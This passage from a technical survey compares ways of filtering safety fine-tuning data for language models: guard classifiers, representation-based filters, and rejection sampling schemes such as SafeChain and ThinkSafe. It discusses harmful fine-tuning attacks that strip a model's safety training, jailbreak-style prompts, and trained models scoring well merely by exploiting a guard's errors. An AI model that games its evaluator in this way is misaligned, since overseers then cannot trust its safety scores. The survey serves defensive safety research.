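The filter deletes prompts based on tags that describe the original conversation, but DeepSeek R1 wrote new answers to the prompts that the developers kept. A tag on the old answer is no evidence that the new one would be harmful. Deleting the prompt also removes the chance to show the model a good answer to a real person's question.

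WildGuard's main role in Olmo 3 is to evaluate the finished models. The developers used it to score answers on all six safety benchmarks they ran during development. They used its label for whether the answer was harmful on HarmBench and WildGuard's own test set, and its label for whether the answer was a refusal on the other four, including XSTest and WildJailbreak. For four more benchmarks held back during development, they used other classifiers or checked multiple-choice answers directly.

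Ai2 released WildGuard, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak as one safety toolkit. Olmo 3's training prompts, two of its six development benchmarks and the judge for all six come from this toolkit. If the toolkit covers some type of harm badly, the training data may lack examples of it and the tests may not reveal the gap.

The problem would be worse if the developers had also filtered with WildGuard. Any harmful answer that WildGuard misclassified as safe would stay in the training data, and WildGuard would probably misclassify similar answers from the finished model. When the Qwen team trained a model against Qwen3Guard, it measured safety with WildGuard and a large general-purpose model instead, so that the trained model couldn't score well merely by exploiting Qwen3Guard's errors.

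### Filtering for politics

The developers of Apertus classified their data with a general language model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* reports that they compared several classifiers against labels from volunteers and chose one built on Qwen3-32B. The volunteers worked in a web application that ran directly on the stored datasets, so labelling, testing and training could go on at the same time.

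"Safety" has a broader meaning here than in the Nemotron pipelines. The Apertus team's safety-related filtering covered licences, overlap with test sets and "ideological sensitivity". Checking licences and finding copied test questions don't require a 32-billion-parameter model, so the team probably used the classifier to find ideologically sensitive examples.

NVIDIA and the Olmo team also removed political material, with simpler tools. Some of the models that generated NVIDIA's data occasionally favored a political entity or promoted nationalistic narratives, so NVIDIA searched for phrases such as "our nation" and "our values" and removed every matching example. The Olmo team removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, along with any response in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese.

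Keyword filters like NVIDIA's are easy to understand and check, but they match a phrase regardless of who is speaking. A filter for "our nation" might well flag a history lesson that quotes a wartime speech.

### What the developers disclose

The table shows what each developer reports about its safety filter. An ablation compares training with and without a component.

| Pipeline | Classifier | What it reads | Threshold | Share removed | Ablation of the filter |
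|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 2 | Guard models, not named | Answers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Content-safety classifier, not named | Answers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Content-moderation classifier, not named | Answers (other classifiers read the prompts) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Olmo 3 Think, safety prompts | None described | – | – | – | – |
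| Olmo 3 Think, WildChat | Moderation tags supplied with the dataset | Prompts and answers | Not given | At most 14.6% and 48.1% | Not given |
| Apertus | Classifier built on Qwen3-32B | Not specified | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The Apertus row covers only the engineering article, which refers readers to the model's technical report for details of the filtering.

The missing names matter because guards differ so much in accuracy and rules. NVIDIA may well have used one of the guard models it publishes, but without a name nobody can check which harmless subjects the guard tends to flag.

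The missing shares also matter, because the share of answers removed indicates how well the steering worked. If the filter removed 1% of the answers, the steering had worked well and much of what the filter removed was probably harmless. If it removed 30%, the steering had often failed, and the guard may have missed a substantial number of unsafe answers. Even a count of the removed answers and a manual review of a hundred of them would help a developer who wants to copy the method.

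The same reports describe other filters much more precisely. The Olmo team published the code for its Chinese-language filter and the share it removed from each dataset, which was as low as 0.04% for one collection of reasoning problems. NVIDIA reported the effect of a quality filter on pretraining data. An extra filtering pass over web pages translated into English removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved accuracy across benchmarks. A similar comparison for a safety filter on SFT data would mean training the model twice, with and without the flagged answers, which is feasible for a small model.

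The closest these reports come to testing the filter is the Olmo team's test of the safety data itself. Adding safety examples to a small SFT mixture raised a reasoning model's average score from 39.2 to 40.9 but lowered a non-reasoning model's from 29.0 to 27.0. In preference training, leaving out the safety prompts lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0. These averages cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, chat and instruction following, but not safety, so they don't measure whether the safety data made the models safer.

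## What deletion does to the safety of the fine-tuned model

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) includes the experiment that NVIDIA and the other developers don't report. It compares a small model trained on an existing dataset with the same model trained after the examples that a guard flags are deleted. The paper calls this deletion baseline "rejection sampling", although it doesn't generate any new answers.

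### Filtering a wholly harmful dataset

The harshest test uses PureBad, a dataset of only harmful examples, to represent a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on either the whole dataset or only the examples that a guard let through. GPT-4o then judged the model's answers to harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The safety score is the share of answers judged safe, or 100% minus the harmful-response rate.

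| Training data | Harmful examples missed | AdvBench safety | HEx-PHI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 90.19% | 75.45% |
| All of PureBad | – | 3.27% | 4.85% |
| PureBad after Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 3% | 79.23% | 56.36% |
| PureBad after Llama Guard 3 8B | 18% | 56.35% | 40.61% |

Deletion prevented most of the damage, mainly because it removed most of the training data. Granite Guardian let through only 3 of every 100 examples, and a perfect guard would have deleted the whole dataset and left the original model unchanged. So the test can't show whether filtering produces a model that is both safe and better at some task.

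The 3% that Granite Guardian missed lowered the model's scores by 11 points on AdvBench and 19 on HEx-PHI, which gives an idea of how much harm a small remainder can do. The researchers made ten passes through the data by default, so the model probably saw each of those examples ten times.

Larger guard models didn't catch more of PureBad. All three Granite Guardian models tested, from 2 to 8 billion parameters, missed 3% of it, while the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 missed 15%, slightly less than the 8B version. The researchers suggest that the two families may differ because their developers trained them on different safety rules. PureBad also seems fairly easy to classify. Llama Guard 3 missed 39% of the harmful items in IBM's pooled tests, so a developer with subtler data should expect more misses than on PureBad.

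### Harmful examples in a mathematics dataset

A more realistic case is a customer who wants a model that is good at mathematics and accidentally uploads a few harmful examples. To test this, the researchers mixed school mathematics problems from GSM8K, harmful examples from PureBad and trusted safe examples in the ratio 9:1:1. They again filtered with Granite Guardian 2B and compared this with several other defences.

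| Method | How it works | HEx-PHI safety | AdvBench safety | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Instruct | Trains on the whole mixture | 73.94% | 89.50% | 34.95% |
| Guard filter | Deletes flagged examples | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the weight changes onto a direction linked to safety training | 76.36% | 97.12% | 34.27% |
| LISA | Alternates between safe and customer data, limiting changes to the weights | 83.94% | 96.54% | 16.68% |
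| Vaccine | Uses adversarial training to make the model harder to corrupt | 58.79% | 91.92% | 28.28% |
| Deep Token | Keeps the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's | 44.55% | 77.50% | 7.96% |
| SEAL | Trains a ranker and keeps the top 80% of the customer's data | 13.03% | 15.77% | 34.19% |

The filter had the highest mathematics score, though its lead over Safe Instruct is small enough to be noise. LISA was slightly safer but, judging by accuracy, learned less than half as much mathematics. The paper's own method, which changes the training loss instead of deleting examples, was safer than the filter on both benchmarks and about as good at mathematics. SEAL's poor result is partly due to the set-up, because SEAL trains only its ranker on the safe examples, not the model.

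The safe examples deserve much of the credit for these scores. The next table puts together AdvBench results from four of the paper's experiments.

| Customer's data | No defence | Filter only | Safe examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad alone | 3.27% | 79.23% | 68.65% | 99.23% |
| Mathematics with some of PureBad | 4.23% | 55.19% | 89.50% | 94.23% |

On the mathematics data, adding safe examples without any filter worked much better than filtering without safe examples, even though harmful PureBad examples made up about 9% of the data in the runs with safe examples and 5% in the runs without them. Using a filter as well as safe examples improved on safe examples alone by 5 points on AdvBench and 9 on HEx-PHI.

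These tests don't measure over-refusal. A model that refused anything suspicious would do well on AdvBench and might still do well at mathematics. The researchers mention over-refusal as a reason a company might not want to add safe examples.

The filter alone did worse on the mathematics data (55%) than on PureBad (79%), which is odd because the mathematics data was 95% harmless before filtering. If the guard again missed 3% of the harmful examples, the missed ones made up only about 0.16% of what remained. Those few examples may have been enough to do the damage, or the mathematics problems may have weakened the model's safety training by themselves, as similar problems did when Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on them. The paper doesn't test ordinary fine-tuning on clean GSM8K, which would help to separate the two explanations.

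### The limit set by false negatives

Suppose a dataset has N examples, of which a share p is harmful. The guard misses a share f of the harmful examples and wrongly flags a share g of the harmless ones. After deletion, Npf harmful examples remain, and they make up this share of the data:

pf / [pf + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

If 5% of the data is harmful and the guard makes no false positives, deletion leaves a harmful share of 0.16% at a miss rate of 3% and 0.94% at a miss rate of 18%. Every example in PureBad is harmful, so whatever remains after deletion is still 100% harmful, and a better guard only makes the dataset smaller.

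The number of harmful examples that a classifier misses grows with the dataset. If 5% of the examples are harmful and the classifier misses 3% of those, filtering would leave 15 harmful examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 1,500 in a dataset of a million. It isn't clear whether the number or the share of remaining harmful examples matters more to the model's safety, because the filtering experiments don't vary one while holding the other fixed.

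Halving p reduces the number of remaining harmful examples just as much as halving f, which is why steering the answering model before filtering, as NVIDIA does, is so useful. A developer who can't produce cleaner data could add a second guard. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 would together miss only 0.5% of PureBad if their mistakes were independent, but the true figure is probably higher because two guards are likely to miss some of the same examples. The second guard would also add false positives.

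### Filtering by the model's own representations

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tried to find harmful examples without a guard model. They ran each example through the language model and took its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. After subtracting the average embedding, they found the direction v along which the examples varied most. An example with centred embedding z then gets the score

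s = ⟨z, v⟩²,

which is large if the example lies far from the average in that direction. They deleted every example whose score was above a threshold, which they chose using 100 labelled examples. A variant averages the scores over several directions.

This works only if harmfulness is one of the main ways the examples differ. That is plausible for the datasets Choi and colleagues built, in which 10% to 30% of the examples were harmful. In a dataset with one harmful example per thousand, the main difference might instead be between code and prose, and the filter would delete either the code or the prose.

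They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with harm labels. When 25% of the pairs were harmful, the filter lowered the harmful-response rate from 39.9% to 28.8%, a relative reduction of 27.8%. Deleting the same number of pairs at random lowered it only to 37.9%. The filter's reduction is much smaller than the guard's on PureBad, but the two experiments used different models, data and judges.

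Perfect labels would not have produced a much larger gain. In the setting where 30% of the pairs were harmful, Choi and colleagues also trained a model only on the pairs labelled harmless. Its harmful-response rate was 32.0%, slightly worse than the 29.6% with their filter.

That's surprising, because the filter is not very accurate. With a single direction, it caught 59% of the harmful pairs, and 46% of the pairs it flagged were harmless. At those rates it would delete about 980 pairs and leave 370 of the 900 harmful ones in the data. Filtering by the labels deletes all 900, so the two filters remove similar amounts of data.

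Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to their filter removing some pairs that are labelled harmless but also weaken the model's safety. The difference is only 2.4 points, and they don't report how much the label-based result varied between runs, so this is weak evidence. Still, later work supports the idea that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety.

The paper doesn't compare the filter with a guard model. The closest baseline uses the language model itself to judge whether each example is harmful, and it did worse than guessing. Choi and colleagues used a moderation classifier to judge the finished models' answers but didn't try it as a filter.

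### How harmless examples weaken safety

A guard checks whether an example contains something harmful, but training on that example also changes how the model responds to other requests. A ten-step answer about baking bread teaches the model about bread and also makes it slightly more likely to answer the next request with ten helpful steps. If the dataset contains no refusals, nothing in it counteracts this tendency.

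*DataShield*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, looks for this change inside Llama 3 8B. It defines a "compliance direction" as the average difference between the model's internal activations when it complied with harmful requests and when it refused them. Fine-tuning on ordinary data moved the activations for harmful requests far in that direction. The activations for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable, so the model could apparently still tell the two apart but had become more likely to comply with harmful ones.

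Li, Li and colleagues (2025) developed *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF) to identify the examples that do the most damage. They first looked for the layer with the most influence on refusals. They scaled each layer's weights up or down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused 110 harmless requests with alarming verbs, such as "kill time". In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the 13th layer had the most influence.

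They then used that layer to represent 100 harmful requests, each paired once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer. An example's risk score is its similarity to the average harmful pair minus its similarity to the average refusal pair. To test the ranking, they trained models on 1,000 examples from either the top or the bottom. The table shows the harmful-response rates of Llama 3.1 8B on DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation.

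| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 13.25% | 13.25% |
| 1,000 random examples | 22.50% | 54.00% |
| 1,000 riskiest by LARF | 49.50% | 84.00% |
| 1,000 least risky by LARF | 0.25% | 3.75% |

The riskiest examples tend to have long, list-like answers. In Alpaca, the answers in the examples riskiest for this model averaged about 350 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset, and 87% were written point by point, compared with 28% overall. Li and colleagues suggest that such answers interfere with the model's tendency to meet harmful requests with a short refusal. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Dolly, where brainstorming and open questions were common among the riskiest examples, while classification and extracting facts from a passage were common among the safest.

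Answer length may also exaggerate the difference between the two ends of the ranking. The least risky Dolly examples had answers averaging about 18 tokens. A model trained on those will probably give very short answers, and it's hard to give useful instructions for making malware in so few words. The low harmful-response rates may therefore reflect short answers as well as better refusals.

Some of the risky examples are not entirely innocent. Zhang and colleagues print a Dolly answer that tells a child how to fake a fever to get out of school. Few guards would flag this answer, and few developers would mind if it were missed, but it does help someone deceive.

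### Deleting the riskiest fifth

Training on the two extremes tests the ranking, but a developer would normally delete the riskiest examples and train on the rest. Three papers tested this by deleting 20% of the data. Two of them are separate papers called *DataShield*, one of which is by Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026).

Wu and colleagues score the data with three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and use the results to filter data for other models. For each scoring model, they find 16 directions that best describe its representations of harmful answers and 16 that best describe refusals. If U is the matrix of one set of directions and h is an example's representation, the share of h that lies along them is

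φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖².

The risk score is φ for the harmful directions minus φ for the refusal directions, averaged over the three models. Averaging is useful because the models disagree about which examples are risky. Wu and colleagues compared the riskiest fifth of examples chosen by pairs of models. On average, the examples chosen by both models made up only 51% of those chosen by either on Alpaca, and 42% on Dolly.

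The table gives average harmful-response rates, calculated from each paper's detailed results. The benchmarks and judges differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Filter | Models trained | No deletion | Random 20% deleted | Riskiest 20% deleted | Guard model among the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARF (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Not given | 22.8% | 20.1% | No |
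| *DataShield* (Zhang and colleagues) | The same three | 64.2% | Not given | 38.6% | Only in the ranking tests |
| *DataShield* (Wu and colleagues) | Phi-3 medium, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B | 48.0% | 42.4% | 15.1% | No |

LARF's safety gain is modest. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, on programming, medicine and mathematics, and deleted 2,000. LARF improved safety by 0 to 6 points over random deletion, and by less than 1 point for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on the medical data. Task scores barely changed.

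The other two papers used Alpaca and Dolly, which seem to do more damage, so a filter has more to prevent. When Zhang and colleagues tried LARF on 10,000 Alpaca examples, it lowered Llama 3.1's rate on DirectHarm4 from 61.75% to 39.50%, and their own filter lowered it to 32.50%. Li and colleagues also trained a smaller part of the model's weights in their deletion test, which may have limited both the damage and the gain from deletion.

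Wu and colleagues have the most convincing result. Their filter did far better than random deletion, and better than SOT, the best rival filter, which averaged 23.7%. It also worked on four models that weren't used in the scoring. The models' win rate against their original versions on general instructions was 67.7%, almost the same as the 68.1% without deletion. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for random deletion or any measure of usefulness in their deletion test, so it's harder to tell how much of their gain came from choosing the right examples.

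### Whether a guard could find these examples

None of the three papers tests the obvious alternative of running a guard over Alpaca or Dolly, deleting what it flags and training on the rest. Li and colleagues use Llama Guard 3 only to judge the trained models, and Wu and colleagues don't include a guard among their baselines.

Zhang and colleagues come closest. They ranked the examples by the probability of "unsafe" that Llama Guard 3 8B assigned and trained models on 1,000 examples from each end. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses on DirectHarm4. The rate was 12.75% before this training.

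| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 riskiest by Llama Guard 3 | 43.75% | 82.50% |
| 1,000 riskiest by DataShield | 63.75% | 91.00% |
| 1,000 safest by Llama Guard 3 | 18.75% | 66.75% |
| 1,000 safest by DataShield | 1.50% | 2.00% |

The guard's riskiest Dolly examples were nearly as damaging as DataShield's, so its scores contain some information about which examples weaken safety. But its safest Dolly examples were very damaging too. In a very similar test, Li and colleagues measured a rate of 55.25% after training on 1,000 random Dolly examples, so the guard's safest examples seem to have been no better than a random selection.

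Zhang and colleagues report a lower figure for random Dolly examples, 37%, which would make the guard look even worse. However, their HEx-PHI rates for random Alpaca and random Dolly examples are identical on all three models, which suggests a mistake in the table.

A guard probably gives most ordinary examples a score close to zero, so the order of their scores means very little. In normal use, it would delete only the examples above its threshold, which might be a handful of the 10,000, and leave nearly all the long, helpful lists in place. Lowering the threshold to delete a fifth of the data would remove more of the damaging examples, but its developers didn't train the guard for that use.

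Li and colleagues point out that developers design safety classifiers to flag clearly harmful content, so training data can pass them and still make a model less safe.

The specialised filters don't fully solve the problem either. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the riskiest fifth of their Dolly sample, Llama 3 still gave harmful answers to 60% of DirectHarm4 prompts, compared with 79% without deletion and 12.75% before fine-tuning. Deleting more would help, but it would also remove some useful data. When Wu and colleagues raised the share deleted from 10% to 80%, the harmful-response rate of Phi-3 medium on HEx-PHI fell from 28.7% to 5.8%.

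Li and colleagues accept that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety and suggest combining it with safer training methods. Adding safe examples is another option, and it worked well in *Shape it Up!*. Wu and colleagues instead removed safety-related examples from their datasets so that any improvement would come from the filter, but a developer has no reason to do the same. Adding a few hundred good refusals might protect the model better than deleting 2,000 harmless answers, and it would leave the rest of the dataset intact.

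## Keeping only safe answers in rejection sampling

Deleting unsafe examples from the fine-tuning data mostly limits the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety, while rejection sampling can make the model safer than it was before, because it trains only on those of its own answers that were judged safe.

Meta used rejection sampling to train Llama 2 in 2023. It was the only reinforcement learning method Meta used until the fourth of the model's five rounds of RLHF. Only the largest version of the model generated answers, and Meta trained the smaller versions on the answers it selected.

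Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For adversarial prompts, it used the safety model to choose between two answers. The language model wrote one answer normally and the other after an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". Because the instruction made some good answers vaguer, Meta kept the second answer only if the safety model scored it higher. Meta left the instruction out of the training example. Newer methods are similar, but they use a guard model that passes or fails each answer.

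### The accepted distribution

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The acceptance rate α is the total probability of all the answers that pass the guard. If the developer keeps only passing answers, they follow the accepted distribution:

p⁺(y | x) = p(y | x) / α if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

Suppose a model answers a request for help with card fraud in three ways. It refuses with an explanation 40% of the time, refuses curtly 10% of the time and gives instructions 50% of the time. A perfect guard passes only the refusals, so α is 0.5. Of the answers it keeps, 80% are refusals with an explanation and 20% are curt refusals. The filter doubles the probability of each kind of refusal, so the ratio between them stays at four to one.

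The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution is from an old one. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the new distribution, then average over answers drawn from the new distribution. The result is zero only if the two are identical. Here every passing answer has become 1/α times as likely, so the average is easy to find:

KL(p⁺ ‖ p) = Σ p⁺(y | x) log [p⁺(y | x) / p(y | x)] = log(1/α) = −log α.

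With natural logarithms, this is 0.11 when α is 0.9 and 1.61 when α is 0.2. The filter changes the model's behaviour most on the prompts where the model usually fails.

No other distribution over passing answers is closer to the original. Lee and colleagues prove this for ThinkSafe by taking any distribution r that gives only passing answers and showing that

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when r is the accepted distribution. In the fraud example, training only on refusals with an explanation would give a divergence of 0.92 instead of 0.69. Staying close to the original model should help the trained model keep its other abilities, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence alone doesn't determine how well it performs.

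The filter usually changes little on harmless prompts. If the guard passes 99% of the answers to a prompt, dropping the rest changes average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Fine-tuning only approximates the distribution of accepted answers. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so an unsafe answer always remains possible. The paper also proves that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient model that writes one token at a time can match the distribution of accepted answers in every case.

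Lee and colleagues show that at most 1 − exp(−δ) of the fine-tuned model's answers will still fail the guard, where δ is the divergence of the accepted distribution from that model. This limit is 10% when δ is 0.1. But δ adds up over the whole answer, so an average of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a δ of 1 and raises the limit to 63%. The guarantee may therefore be too weak to be useful for long reasoning traces.

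### How many answers have to pass

If each answer passes with probability α, a developer who draws until one passes needs 1/α draws on average. Let E be this average. The first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − α the developer has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − α)E, which gives E = 1/α.

Most developers instead draw a fixed number of answers per prompt and need a rule for which prompts to keep. They can keep a prompt only if every answer passes, then choose one answer at random, or they can keep it if any answer passes. If they draw five answers independently and each passes with probability α, the first rule keeps a prompt with probability α⁵ and the second keeps it with probability 1 − (1 − α)⁵.

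| Acceptance rate α | Average draws for one passing answer | Kept if all five pass | Kept if any one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

If a dataset has equal numbers of these three kinds of prompt, 95% of the prompts the all-five rule keeps are the easiest kind, compared with 38% under the any-one rule. The all-five rule discards the prompts the model handles worst, where training on a safe answer would help most.

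Two results suggest that hard prompts are worth keeping. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) selected 700 of about 40,000 safety examples, favouring cases where the model showed signs of refusing while it reasoned but stopped showing them just before it answered. Training on them made models about as safe as training on the whole set. Fang and colleagues found that revising failed answers produced safer models than leaving those examples out.

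The any-one rule also favours easy prompts if the developer keeps every passing answer. A prompt with an α of 0.9 then contributes 4.5 answers on average, and a prompt with an α of 0.2 contributes 1. Keeping one answer per prompt avoids this. Lambert notes that the literature doesn't document such choices well, including which prompts to use.

Mathematics datasets have the same problem when developers keep only correct solutions. *DART-Math* (2024) found that one such dataset had lost over half of the hardest problems, although the models tested could solve more than 99% of problems on a standard test when given enough attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore samples more answers for harder problems, such as 2, 10 and 100 for three increasing levels of difficulty.

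Drawing more answers is riskier for safety data than for arithmetic because a guard is less reliable than a check of an arithmetic answer. Suppose the guard misses 10% of unsafe answers and never flags a safe one. If the model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, about 1% of the passing answers are unsafe. If it answers safely only 20% of the time, 29% of the passing answers are unsafe. If it never answers safely, ten draws still produce one passing answer on average, and every passing answer is unsafe.

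This is the best argument for the all-five rule. The rule removes the prompts whose passing answers are least trustworthy, though it doesn't make the guard more accurate on any given prompt.

### SafeChain

The best-known use of the all-five rule is SafeChain, a dataset of safe answers with reasoning traces. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, divided equally among four categories. DeepSeek's R1-70B, a Llama model trained to reason like the much larger R1, wrote five answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the prompts for which Llama Guard judged all five answers safe, then chose one answer to each at random, which left 40,000 pairs.

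| Kind of prompt | Prompts sampled | Prompts kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88% |
| Harmless, written like a jailbreak | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88% |
| Harmful, plain | 12,500 | 8,591 | 69% |
| Harmful, written as a jailbreak | 12,500 | 9,297 | 74% |

The total of exactly 40,000 and the identical counts for the two harmless categories suggest that the researchers trimmed the data after filtering. If so, more prompts passed the filter than the table shows, but the harmful prompts still clearly failed more often.

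The rule kept far more harmful prompts than a single acceptance rate would predict. Jiang and colleagues also tested R1-70B on 60 harmful prompts from the StrongReject benchmark, drawing five answers to each. Individual answers were safe 60% of the time. If α were 0.6 for every prompt, all five answers would be safe for only 8% of prompts, but they were safe for 33%. The model must handle some prompts almost perfectly and others very badly. Because of this variation, the all-five rule removes fewer prompts overall, but it still removes the ones where the model most needs training.

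Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned R1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, on SafeChain. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5.

| R1-7B | Safe answers, StrongReject | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuned on SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |

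SafeChain's reasoning traces are a likely explanation for why it improved safety so much less than GPT-3.5's answers, since both datasets have the same prompts. When Jiang and colleagues made the original R1-7B skip its reasoning, without any training, its StrongReject score rose to 99.7%. GPT-3.5's answers may have worked largely by teaching the model to reply without reasoning, which would also explain the damage to the model's coding.

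### Asking the model to refuse before filtering

ThinkSafe raises the acceptance rate by adding an instruction to each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then writes one reasoning trace and answer. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Llama Guard 3 removes the responses it labels unsafe, and the model trains on the rest, paired with the original prompts.

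The guard has few answers left to remove. It discarded 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts and 0.74% of its answers to harmless ones. It discarded more from weaker models, including 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to harmful prompts and 12.9% of those from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

The prompts come from SafeChain, so they have probably already passed the all-five filter. That filter would have removed the prompts that R1-70B handled badly, so the retention rates might be lower on an unfiltered set.

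Lee and colleagues combine four percentages into a safety average, where lower is better. Three are harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and the fourth is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refuses. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, with a reasoning average from three mathematics tests and one science test, GPQA.

| Training data | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Safety average | Reasoning average |
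|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% | 76.1% |
| Own answers, all-five rule | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 21.3% | Not given |
| SafeChain | 41.2% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 29.4% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 78.6% |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 1.9% | 28.1% | 37.6% | 23.0% | 78.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 78.4% |

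STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples that a larger model wrote and a language model selected. DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with a short fixed trace and an immediate refusal.

Filtering the model's own answers with the all-five rule didn't help. This fits the calculation above, in which the surviving harmful prompts are mostly ones that Qwen3-8B already refuses and so learns very little from. But ThinkSafe both adds the refusal instruction and needs only one answer to pass, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. A version without the instruction that kept any passing answer would show how much of the improvement comes from each change.

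Over-refusal stayed low, with a highest rate of 6.4%, but it rose slightly on eight of the nine models that Lee and colleagues trained. These results, from their tables, conflict with their statement that over-refusal often fell below the original model's level.

The rise in Qwen3-8B's reasoning average probably has little to do with ThinkSafe. Most of the rise comes from GPQA, where the score went from 50.7% to 59.7%. All five other methods tested on this model also raised its GPQA score, to between 57.8% and 61.2%.

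ThinkSafe also takes less time than reinforcement learning with the guard's score as a reward. On Qwen3-0.6B, generating the data and training took about three hours, while reinforcement learning took 21. The model trained with reinforcement learning was also less safe, averaging 37.0% against 29.7% for ThinkSafe, where lower is safer.

The instruction changes which safe answers the model trains on. If it made every safe answer twice as likely, the accepted distribution would stay the same and the developer would waste fewer draws. But an instruction to refuse probably makes flat refusals more likely to a greater degree than answers that decline one part of a request and help with another. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on this distortion that depends on how unevenly the instruction affects the safe answers. Kim and colleagues saw a related weakness in their experiments on controlled writing,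 where prompting a model to meet a constraint seemed to make its output less diverse than it should have been.

Simply worded instructions worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, moving the instruction to the end of the prompt made little difference, but asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing produced less safe models.

### Self-generated and teacher-written answers

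ThinkSafe's other main idea is that a model should learn safety from its own answers, because a teacher's answers pull it further from its original behaviour. In the table's SafeChain row, for example, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 4.5% of StrongReject prompts before training on R1-70B's filtered answers and 39% afterwards.

All of those training answers had passed Llama Guard, but the model may also have learned R1-70B's general way of reasoning about requests, including its willingness to comply. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1-70B itself answered about 40% of StrongReject prompts unsafely. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that safe answers from an unsafe teacher can still make a model less safe.

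Training on teacher-written data harmed small models' reasoning more than training on their own answers. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning average fell from 45.0% to 39.9% after training on SafeChain, which is teacher-written, and to 44.0% with ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own answers. Self-generated answers were also much more predictable to the model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and has a minimum of 1, was 1.55 for Qwen3-1.7B on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1.

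These datasets also differ in size and style, so to isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, Lee and colleagues used the same refusal instruction with two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, and trained each on the other's answers. Qwen3's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. R1-Distill also lost some reasoning ability, but its safety average improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own answers.

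Training on a safer teacher's answers can improve a model's safety more than training on its own, but can also weaken its reasoning. On R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1, which uses a teacher, reached a safety average of 13.6% (lower is safer) and a reasoning average of 64.5%. ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own answers, reached 19.1% and 67.6%. Self-generated answers seem most useful when the model already knows how to refuse. Lee and colleagues note that a model with no safety training might not produce good refusals even when instructed to, and would then need a teacher or reinforcement learning.

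### When the same guard filters and grades

ThinkSafe used Llama Guard 3 both to filter its training data and to classify the finished model's answers as safe or harmful. Jiang and colleagues also used Llama Guard for both. This makes it harder to tell whether a model has become safer or only better at producing answers that Llama Guard labels safe.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves that when several scoring models each choose the best answer from the same samples, no model scores another's choices higher than its own. A high score from the model that made the selection is therefore weak evidence of quality.

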